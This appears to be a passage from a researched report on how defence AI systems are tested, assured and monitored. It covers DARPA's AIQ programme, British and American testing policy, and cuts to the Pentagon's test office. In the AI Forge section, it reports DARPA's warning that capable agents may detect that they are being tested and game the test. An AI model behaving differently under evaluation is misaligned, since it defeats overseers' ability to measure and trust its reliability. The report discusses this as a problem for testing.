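Uncertainty may also help developers choose which saved version of a model to use. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Machine Learning Models via Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection*, propose choosing the version that performs best on the training examples with the highest uncertainty. They presented the method at a defence conference, but the result they showed was for a very small language model solving mathematics problems. Accuracy was 44.1% with their method, compared with 41.0–42.7% with other selection methods.

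### DARPA's attempt at a general theory

A benchmark measures a model's performance only on the questions it contains. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the solicitation for the AIQ programme, hypothesises that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, will make it possible to guarantee what an AI system can do. The solicitation adds that these guarantees should cover when and why a capability will or will not appear.

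According to the solicitation, poor scoring explains some apparent surprises, such as abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Suppose a task has ten steps and earns credit only if all are right. If accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, success on the whole task jumps from 11% to 60%, even though the skill itself has improved smoothly.

DARPA divides the problem into three levels:

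- *Specific problems.* Given results on some questions, researchers predict results on similar ones that they held back. Predictions should be within 5% of the test value.
- *Classes of problems.* Researchers predict performance across a whole region of related problems, defined by language ability, problem type and domain. They also study how skills combine, for example whether a model that can read a map and calculate fuel use can plan a fuel-efficient route.
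- *Natural classes.* Researchers start with a class of problems and work out which model design will suit it. The solicitation's example is whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

Among the tools it suggests for the first level is *Lipschitz continuity*, a limit on how fast a function can change:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *y*)

If a model's score for an answer is 0.3 above the pass mark, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between prompts (*L* = 2), every prompt within a distance of 0.15 must also pass. One test would then cover all of those prompts. Distance is hard to define, however, because "attack at dawn" and "do not attack at dawn" are close in spelling but opposite in meaning.

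The 5% target is useful for comparing models but too loose for strict requirements. A theory that predicted a 1% error rate would still meet the target if the measured rate were 5%.

Theory teams derive the predictions, and separate evaluation teams test them on large models and datasets. This makes it harder for theorists to choose only the tests that suit them. The programme has two 18-month phases, the first covering specific problems and classes, and the second covering combinations of classes and model designs. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an award to SRI International on 15 May 2025. Eighteen months from that date is November 2026, so the evaluation at the end of the first phase may not have happened yet.

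### MAGNET

The software company Kitware leads AIQ's testing under a $3.7 million contract, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Kitware is building MAGNET, an open toolkit that runs experiments to check whether a theoretical claim holds. An *evaluation card* records each claim with its assumptions and limits, and serves as an agreement between the developer and the tester.

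A hypothetical card might state that a model's accuracy on 100 sampled logistics questions will be within five percentage points of its accuracy on all such questions. For a model that is 85% accurate, this claim would fail more than one time in ten because of random sampling alone. The card therefore also has to state how often the claim may fail. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a failure is due to chance or a faulty theory.

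*MAGNET*, the workshop paper on the toolkit, described a prototype in late 2025 and set out plans rather than findings. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), an update from 31 August, describes a July workshop in Seoul and work on using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Proof checking can catch errors in a derivation, but not a false assumption about a real model. The update gives no figures for how well any theory predicted a model's performance, and no public AIQ result appears to guarantee performance on a military task.

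### General guarantees or bounded tasks?

The case for general guarantees rests partly on engineering history. DARPA points out that engineers build reliable bridges and jets because mathematics lets them predict untested behaviour. Some regularities in language models also support predictions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of model versions to estimate the accuracy attainable with a given amount of training computation. When they checked these limits against later models, the share of models within them was less than 2% off the expected share on four of six benchmarks. The limit for mathematics kept rising. Such predictions help a buyer to judge what accuracy is attainable, but not whether a particular model will answer the next question correctly.

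Some researchers go further and prove statistical bounds on a language model's errors. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) tested one such method on natural text, using models that have 11,072 weights and read 32 characters at a time. SALUTE's adapted model is about 700,000 times larger, and a single set of MA-Bench documents is between 36,000 and 243,000 characters long.

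*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use predictions, describes many guarantees that hold only if the predictor meets a stated condition. No result in the survey proves unconditionally that a particular language model meets such a condition, or extends a general guarantee to free-form text. Good calibration alone would not be enough to establish these guarantees for a language model.

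On the more cautious view, testers should measure reliability only on bounded tasks. Suppose a model has to copy the grid reference from reports in a known format. Each report has one right answer, which ordinary software can check. If the model made no mistakes on 299 independent reports, testers could claim 99% reliability at 95% confidence. The claim would apply to one version of the model, with fixed instructions and settings, on reports like those in the test. It would not cover the model's advice about what to do at that location.

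This approach works now, but it requires a lot of testing for a model with many uses. Two hundred tasks at 299 examples each would need 59,800 checked answers, and testing would have to start again with each new model, which the Pentagon wants in use within 30 days of release. Staff will also give the model tasks that aren't on the list. A successful theory of problem classes would reduce the work by showing which untested tasks a result covers. Until AIQ or another project produces such a theory and it holds up in independent tests, a single reliability figure for a general-purpose model has little meaning.

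DARPA's newer research agenda, *AI Forge*, focuses less on mathematical guarantees and seeks evaluations that credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in use. DARPA drew it up in 2026 with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testers would disrupt the agent's surroundings during a task, change the benchmarks regularly, and estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures as well as average performance. The agenda also calls for measures of resistance to attack that are credible enough for certification decisions, and for models that detect the limits of their competence and request help.

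DARPA also warns that capable agents may learn that they are being tested and "game" the test, which would undermine even a large, well-designed trial. The zero-failure rule works for a fuse because it behaves the same way on a test bench as in a shell. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, more trials of the same kind will narrow the confidence interval around a failure rate that does not hold in use.

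## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and when must it be renewed?

An official has to judge whether the test results, given their gaps, justify a particular use of a system. Somebody has to judge this again when the model or its surroundings change.

### An assurance case for the drone classifier

An assurance case usually starts with one claim about the intended use and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the first version of the imagined drone-video classifier, the main claim might be that, in clear daylight, fewer than 1% of vehicles get a wrong "armoured vehicle" label that the crew then accepts. The argument is that a wrong label does harm only if the classifier produces it and the crew misses it. The evidence below is invented:

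| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels at most 4.1% of vehicles | 873 of 900 daylight images right; bound at 95% confidence | The images may come from only a few flights |
| The crew accepts at most 20% of wrong labels | The crew caught 45 of 50 planted mistakes; bound at 95% confidence | The crew knew it was taking part in a trial |
| The system shows labels only in clear daylight | Fully tested ordinary code hides labels when the picture is too dark | The code does not recognise thin smoke |
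| The other claims stay true in service | People check a random sample every week | They may not know what a distant vehicle was |

Even if every mistake were a wrong "armoured vehicle" label, the share the crew accepted would be at most 0.041 × 0.20, or about 0.8%. That supports the main claim, but with less confidence than one would infer from the table. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. The crew may also find the classifier's real mistakes harder to spot than the planted ones.

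Thin smoke raises a more serious doubt. The classifier mislabelled 45% of its smoke images, and if the crew accepted 20% of those wrong labels, they would accept a mistake for 9% of vehicles in smoke. If just 5% of the vehicles it labels are in smoke that the code does not detect, the overall rate of accepted mistakes rises to about 1.2% and the main claim fails. The developers would gain more from a way to detect smoke than from another 900 daylight images.

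*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising American defence assurance around explicit claims of this kind, in three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Written claims make disagreements easier to locate but don't settle them. One assessor might accept a trial with 50 planted mistakes, while another might ask for 300. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions about certifying autonomous machinery, identifies a problem here: the need for objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would always reach the same verdict. Auditors also need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science.

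### What British policy leaves to the risk owner

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, is the policy behind some of the requirements in the AI Model Arena. It requires the confidence a team builds in a system to match how much people will rely on it, but it sets no numerical threshold for reliability and states that it will not provide a scale of dependability. Risk owners, the officials who answer for the consequences of a failure, judge whether the evidence is adequate.

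Some of the policy's requirements are firm. Teams must define performance targets for the operating conditions and show that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must test realistic edge cases and show that the system behaves safely on inputs outside its intended conditions. They must keep separate data for training, developers' tests and verification by another team. If the difficulty of assuring a learned component creates too much risk, they must not use AI.

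Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and impact of harm. For minor and moderate risks, the part of the ministry running the project can decide. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

The rating uses *residual* risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This makes sense for well-tested safeguards. But if a team assumes that the drone crew will catch nearly every wrong label, the rating may fall low enough for a more junior official to approve the system. If the crew actually misses one in five of those labels, that official will have been too junior to make the decision.

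Where AI replaces people or older technology, JSP 936 suggests that teams may be able to use a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which requires the new system to perform at least as well overall. A system can meet this requirement and still perform worse in some conditions. Suppose human analysts label 92% of vehicles correctly in daylight and 70% in smoke, while a classifier manages 97% and 55%. If a fifth of the vehicles are in smoke, the classifier is slightly better overall, at 88.6% against 87.6%, but a unit that often works in smoke would be worse off with it.

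The ministry describes the policy as in many respects an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and that part's executive board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance to the ministry's second most senior civil servant. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), every major part has nominated an officer.

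### What the Pentagon's testing manual requires

American operational testers have more detailed instructions in the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. The manual covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

The manual's most useful safeguard is an independent test dataset that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the development data, represent operational conditions, and include some inputs unlike the training data. Testers must also state how they will judge the dataset's adequacy, for instance by measuring how closely it matches the operating environment or whether it lacks important combinations of conditions.

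Each programme's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Neither the manual nor JSP 936 sets a numerical pass mark for them. The minimum values come from the programme's own requirements. Testers evaluate the system and report their findings, while a separate official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the programme moves to its next stage.

Each programme can reasonably set its own threshold for acceptable performance, since an error rate that is harmless in sorting spare parts could be disastrous in choosing targets. But this also allows officials to change the threshold after they have seen the results. If a classifier scores 93% against an informal threshold of 95%, they can decide afterwards that 92% is enough. Recording the threshold, the confidence level and the operating conditions before the test would prevent this. JSP 936 says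 that teams "should" state acceptable performance along with their requirements, but does not oblige them to.

The manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, for which test procedures are most mature. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning until test procedures for those mature, so a programme that fields a language model cannot yet rely on it for a test method.

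### When the surroundings change

A fielded model's performance can drift even if nobody changes the model. Suppose the retrained drone classifier joins a unit that sees 60% of its vehicles by day, 30% at dusk and 10% in smoke. Its expected accuracy is 91.8%. If fighting intensifies and the mix becomes 40% by day, 30% at dusk and 30% in smoke, expected accuracy falls to 84.2%.

Testers can estimate the effect of that change by reweighting their old results. Reweighting will not work if an opponent starts draping truck canvas over armoured vehicles, because the classifier's accuracy in daylight will also have changed. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system can test well and then fail after six months of use.

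Developers usually respond by retraining on recent images. This can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after every update. Repeated checks of existing behaviour are called *regression tests*. The Pentagon's manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the model, and which regression tests will follow.

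### Two versions with the same score

An overall score is a poor regression test. Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier each label 950 of the same 1,000 images correctly. They might fail on the same 50 images, or they might have no failures in common:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 900 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 0 |

Here the new version has corrected all 50 of the old mistakes and made 50 new ones. Both versions are 95% accurate, but they disagree on 10% of the images.

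The new failures may also share a cause. If the test set contains 60 images of fuel tankers and all 50 new failures are among them, accuracy on tankers has fallen from 100% to 17%. Soldiers who have learned to trust the "truck" label on tankers cannot see this drop in the overall score. An older version may be safer for them than a new one with the same accuracy, because they know where the older one fails.

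A release rule could limit the number of images that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right, and allow no new failures on a short list of critical cases such as ambulances. If the new version correctly labels all 950 images that the old one got right, and the images are independent, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it will mislabel no more than about 0.3% of such images in similar conditions. But a release rule like this may reject a version that is much better overall, so somebody has to decide how many corrections are worth one new failure.

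The Pentagon's manual makes testers and a trusted agent appointed by the programme responsible for withholding the independent dataset from developers, so that developers cannot practise on it. Under the manual, the dataset is also expected to grow over time.

### What earlier evidence can be kept

Repeating every test after every change would be slow and often unnecessary. What a team can keep depends on whether the model or its surroundings changed:

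| Evidence | After retraining | After the surroundings change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test images | Keep, and add new ones | Keep, and add the new conditions |
| Accuracy in each condition | Measure again | Keep if each condition still looks the same |
| Operational profile | Keep | Estimate again |
| Calibration of scores | Fit again | Check again |
| Proofs about the network | Prove again | Still true, but may cover fewer of the inputs |
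| Tests of the surrounding code | Keep if the code is unchanged | Keep |
| Trials with the crew | Repeat if the mistakes are of a new kind | Repeat if the crew's workload has changed |

Moving a model to different hardware can also invalidate evidence, even if its training is unchanged. After a substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system, JSP 936 requires a new demonstration that the model performs satisfactorily. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers should consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for another platform.

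### Monitoring without the right answers

A drone unit that gets no prompt feedback on its classifier's labels can still monitor the classifier's inputs and outputs for changes, such as images getting darker or the share of "armoured vehicle" labels doubling in a week. A rise in those labels could come from a failing classifier or an approaching tank battalion, so the unit has to investigate before it blames the classifier.

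People can also label a random sample of the footage afterwards. Suppose they check 200 independent images a week from a classifier that should be 95% accurate, and raise an alarm if they find 18 or more mistakes. While the classifier remains 95% accurate, they would raise a false alarm less than once a year on average. If accuracy fell to 85%, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be more than 99%. If it fell to 90%, the chance would be only about 70% each week.

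The sample has to be random, and in practice it often won't be, because crews tend to follow up vehicles that the system has labelled "armoured". If they find that 90 of 100 such labels are right, the system's precision is 90%. But if another 50 armoured vehicles were labelled "truck", the system has found only 90 of 140, a recall of 64%, and the crew's records won't show the misses if nobody checks the vehicles labelled "truck".

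Both countries require monitoring but do not specify how often. JSP 936 calls for performance checks at "an appropriate rate", and for additional expert checks of the output where AI supports risky decisions. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must take it out of use until someone with the right level of authority has reviewed it. CSIS finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the monitoring duty. This matters because a supplier may control the logs and updates that monitoring depends on.

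The Pentagon's manual requires testers to support timely detection of drift and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Programme managers must also define in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. Returning to an earlier version helps if retraining caused the fault, but not if the surroundings have changed and the earlier version fails in them too.

### The case for speed

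On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that treats slow testing as a military risk (Department of War, 2026). Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases.

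The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and permission to operate on military networks. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth described such barriers in a speech as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, so it cannot waive the operational testing duties that Congress has written into law. Many of the manual's detailed rules, such as those on withheld data, appear to be department policy, so the board could probably waive them.

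The argument for speed is serious. An opponent will not wait for the Pentagon to finish its tests, and a model that takes a year to approve may be obsolete by the time troops receive it. Hegseth also wants to replace some advance testing with experience, by giving AI to operators, collecting feedback within days and releasing corrections quickly. The 2025 assurance framework, which aims for both speed and rigour, also states that uncertainty about testing and assurance has helped to slow adoption.

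Whether adopting a new model before it is fully tested reduces mistakes depends partly on how soon users notice if it is worse. Suppose a unit produces 10,000 summaries a month with a model that gets 5% wrong, and fully testing its replacement would take three months. The replacement has an 80% chance of getting only 3% wrong and a 20% chance of getting 15% wrong. Weighted by these chances, adopting it at once prevents 480 mistakes over the three months if it is better. If it is worse, it adds 600 when the unit takes three months to notice and go back to the old model, but only 200 when the unit takes one month. Immediate adoption therefore leads to an average of 280 fewer mistakes if monitoring catches a worse model within a month, but 120 more if that takes three months.

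This calculation gives every mistake the same weight, which is reasonable for routine summaries but not for targets. Operators also can't report mistakes they don't notice, such as a fact missing from an otherwise accurate brief. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, usage, mission impact and the "objectivity" of models, but the public memorandum does not require a measure of error rates.

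A 30-day limit can leave time to test a new model on bounded tasks, which testers can do within days if they keep withheld questions and automatic checks ready. Trials with crews and live exercises are much harder to fit in. The limit also applies to frontier models, most of which the manual's procedures don't cover because they are generative.

### The critics' case and the October audit

Critics mainly argue that the Pentagon is speeding up adoption while it lacks the people who should check the results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which was meant to speed adoption by making systems trustworthy. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

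According to Military Times, the division in charge of the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April. A council for sharing problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to issue a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill vacancies during a restructuring.

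GAO also surveyed ten components of the department, such as military services and defence agencies. Six said that sharing resources and good practice would help them build the department's responsible-AI tenets into their systems. Officials from four components described difficulties during the council's absence that more collaboration could have eased. These are officials' own accounts from a selected group of components. The survey covered organisations rather than individual systems, so it did not measure how many of the 378 uses have been adequately tested or how often any of them fails.

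Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. On this view, testing helps troops learn a system's limits, so cutting it may slow adoption if troops stop trusting the systems they receive. Three Democratic senators wrote in September that recent events had made them more concerned that the department was putting acceleration and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

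### A smaller test office

The cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) began before the AI strategy. Hegseth said in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that did not support operational agility or the efficient use of resources. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported 94 employees before the order, fewer than the 126 civilian posts in the later audit, possibly because some authorised posts were vacant. The order left 15 service members and the 30 civilians. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services conduct the tests.

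GAO concluded in June 2026 that the changes had left the office less able to oversee the weapon programmes on its list. Each remaining staff member had to take on more programmes, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports gaps in expertise in fields such as electronic warfare. It also reports that the office had decided some of the programmes that came off the list no longer needed its oversight.

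Fast-track programmes get little of this oversight. In fiscal 2024, the office received $10.6 million to cover more of them, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times.

Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do its work, especially the annual report required by law. The 2024 edition was 498 pages long, according to CBS News. The office still published the next edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March 2026, about two months later in the year than the previous one. In the introduction, Carroll Quade, the acting head, says that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and to provide rigorous, independent evaluations. This is the office's own assessment, and GAO's findings three months later on the office's capacity are a reason to treat it with caution.

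On 30 July, the office removed the links on its website to annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has archived the reports. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) objected to the removal in an August letter. Without POGO's archive, outsiders would find it harder to compare the office's recent judgements with those it made when it had more staff.
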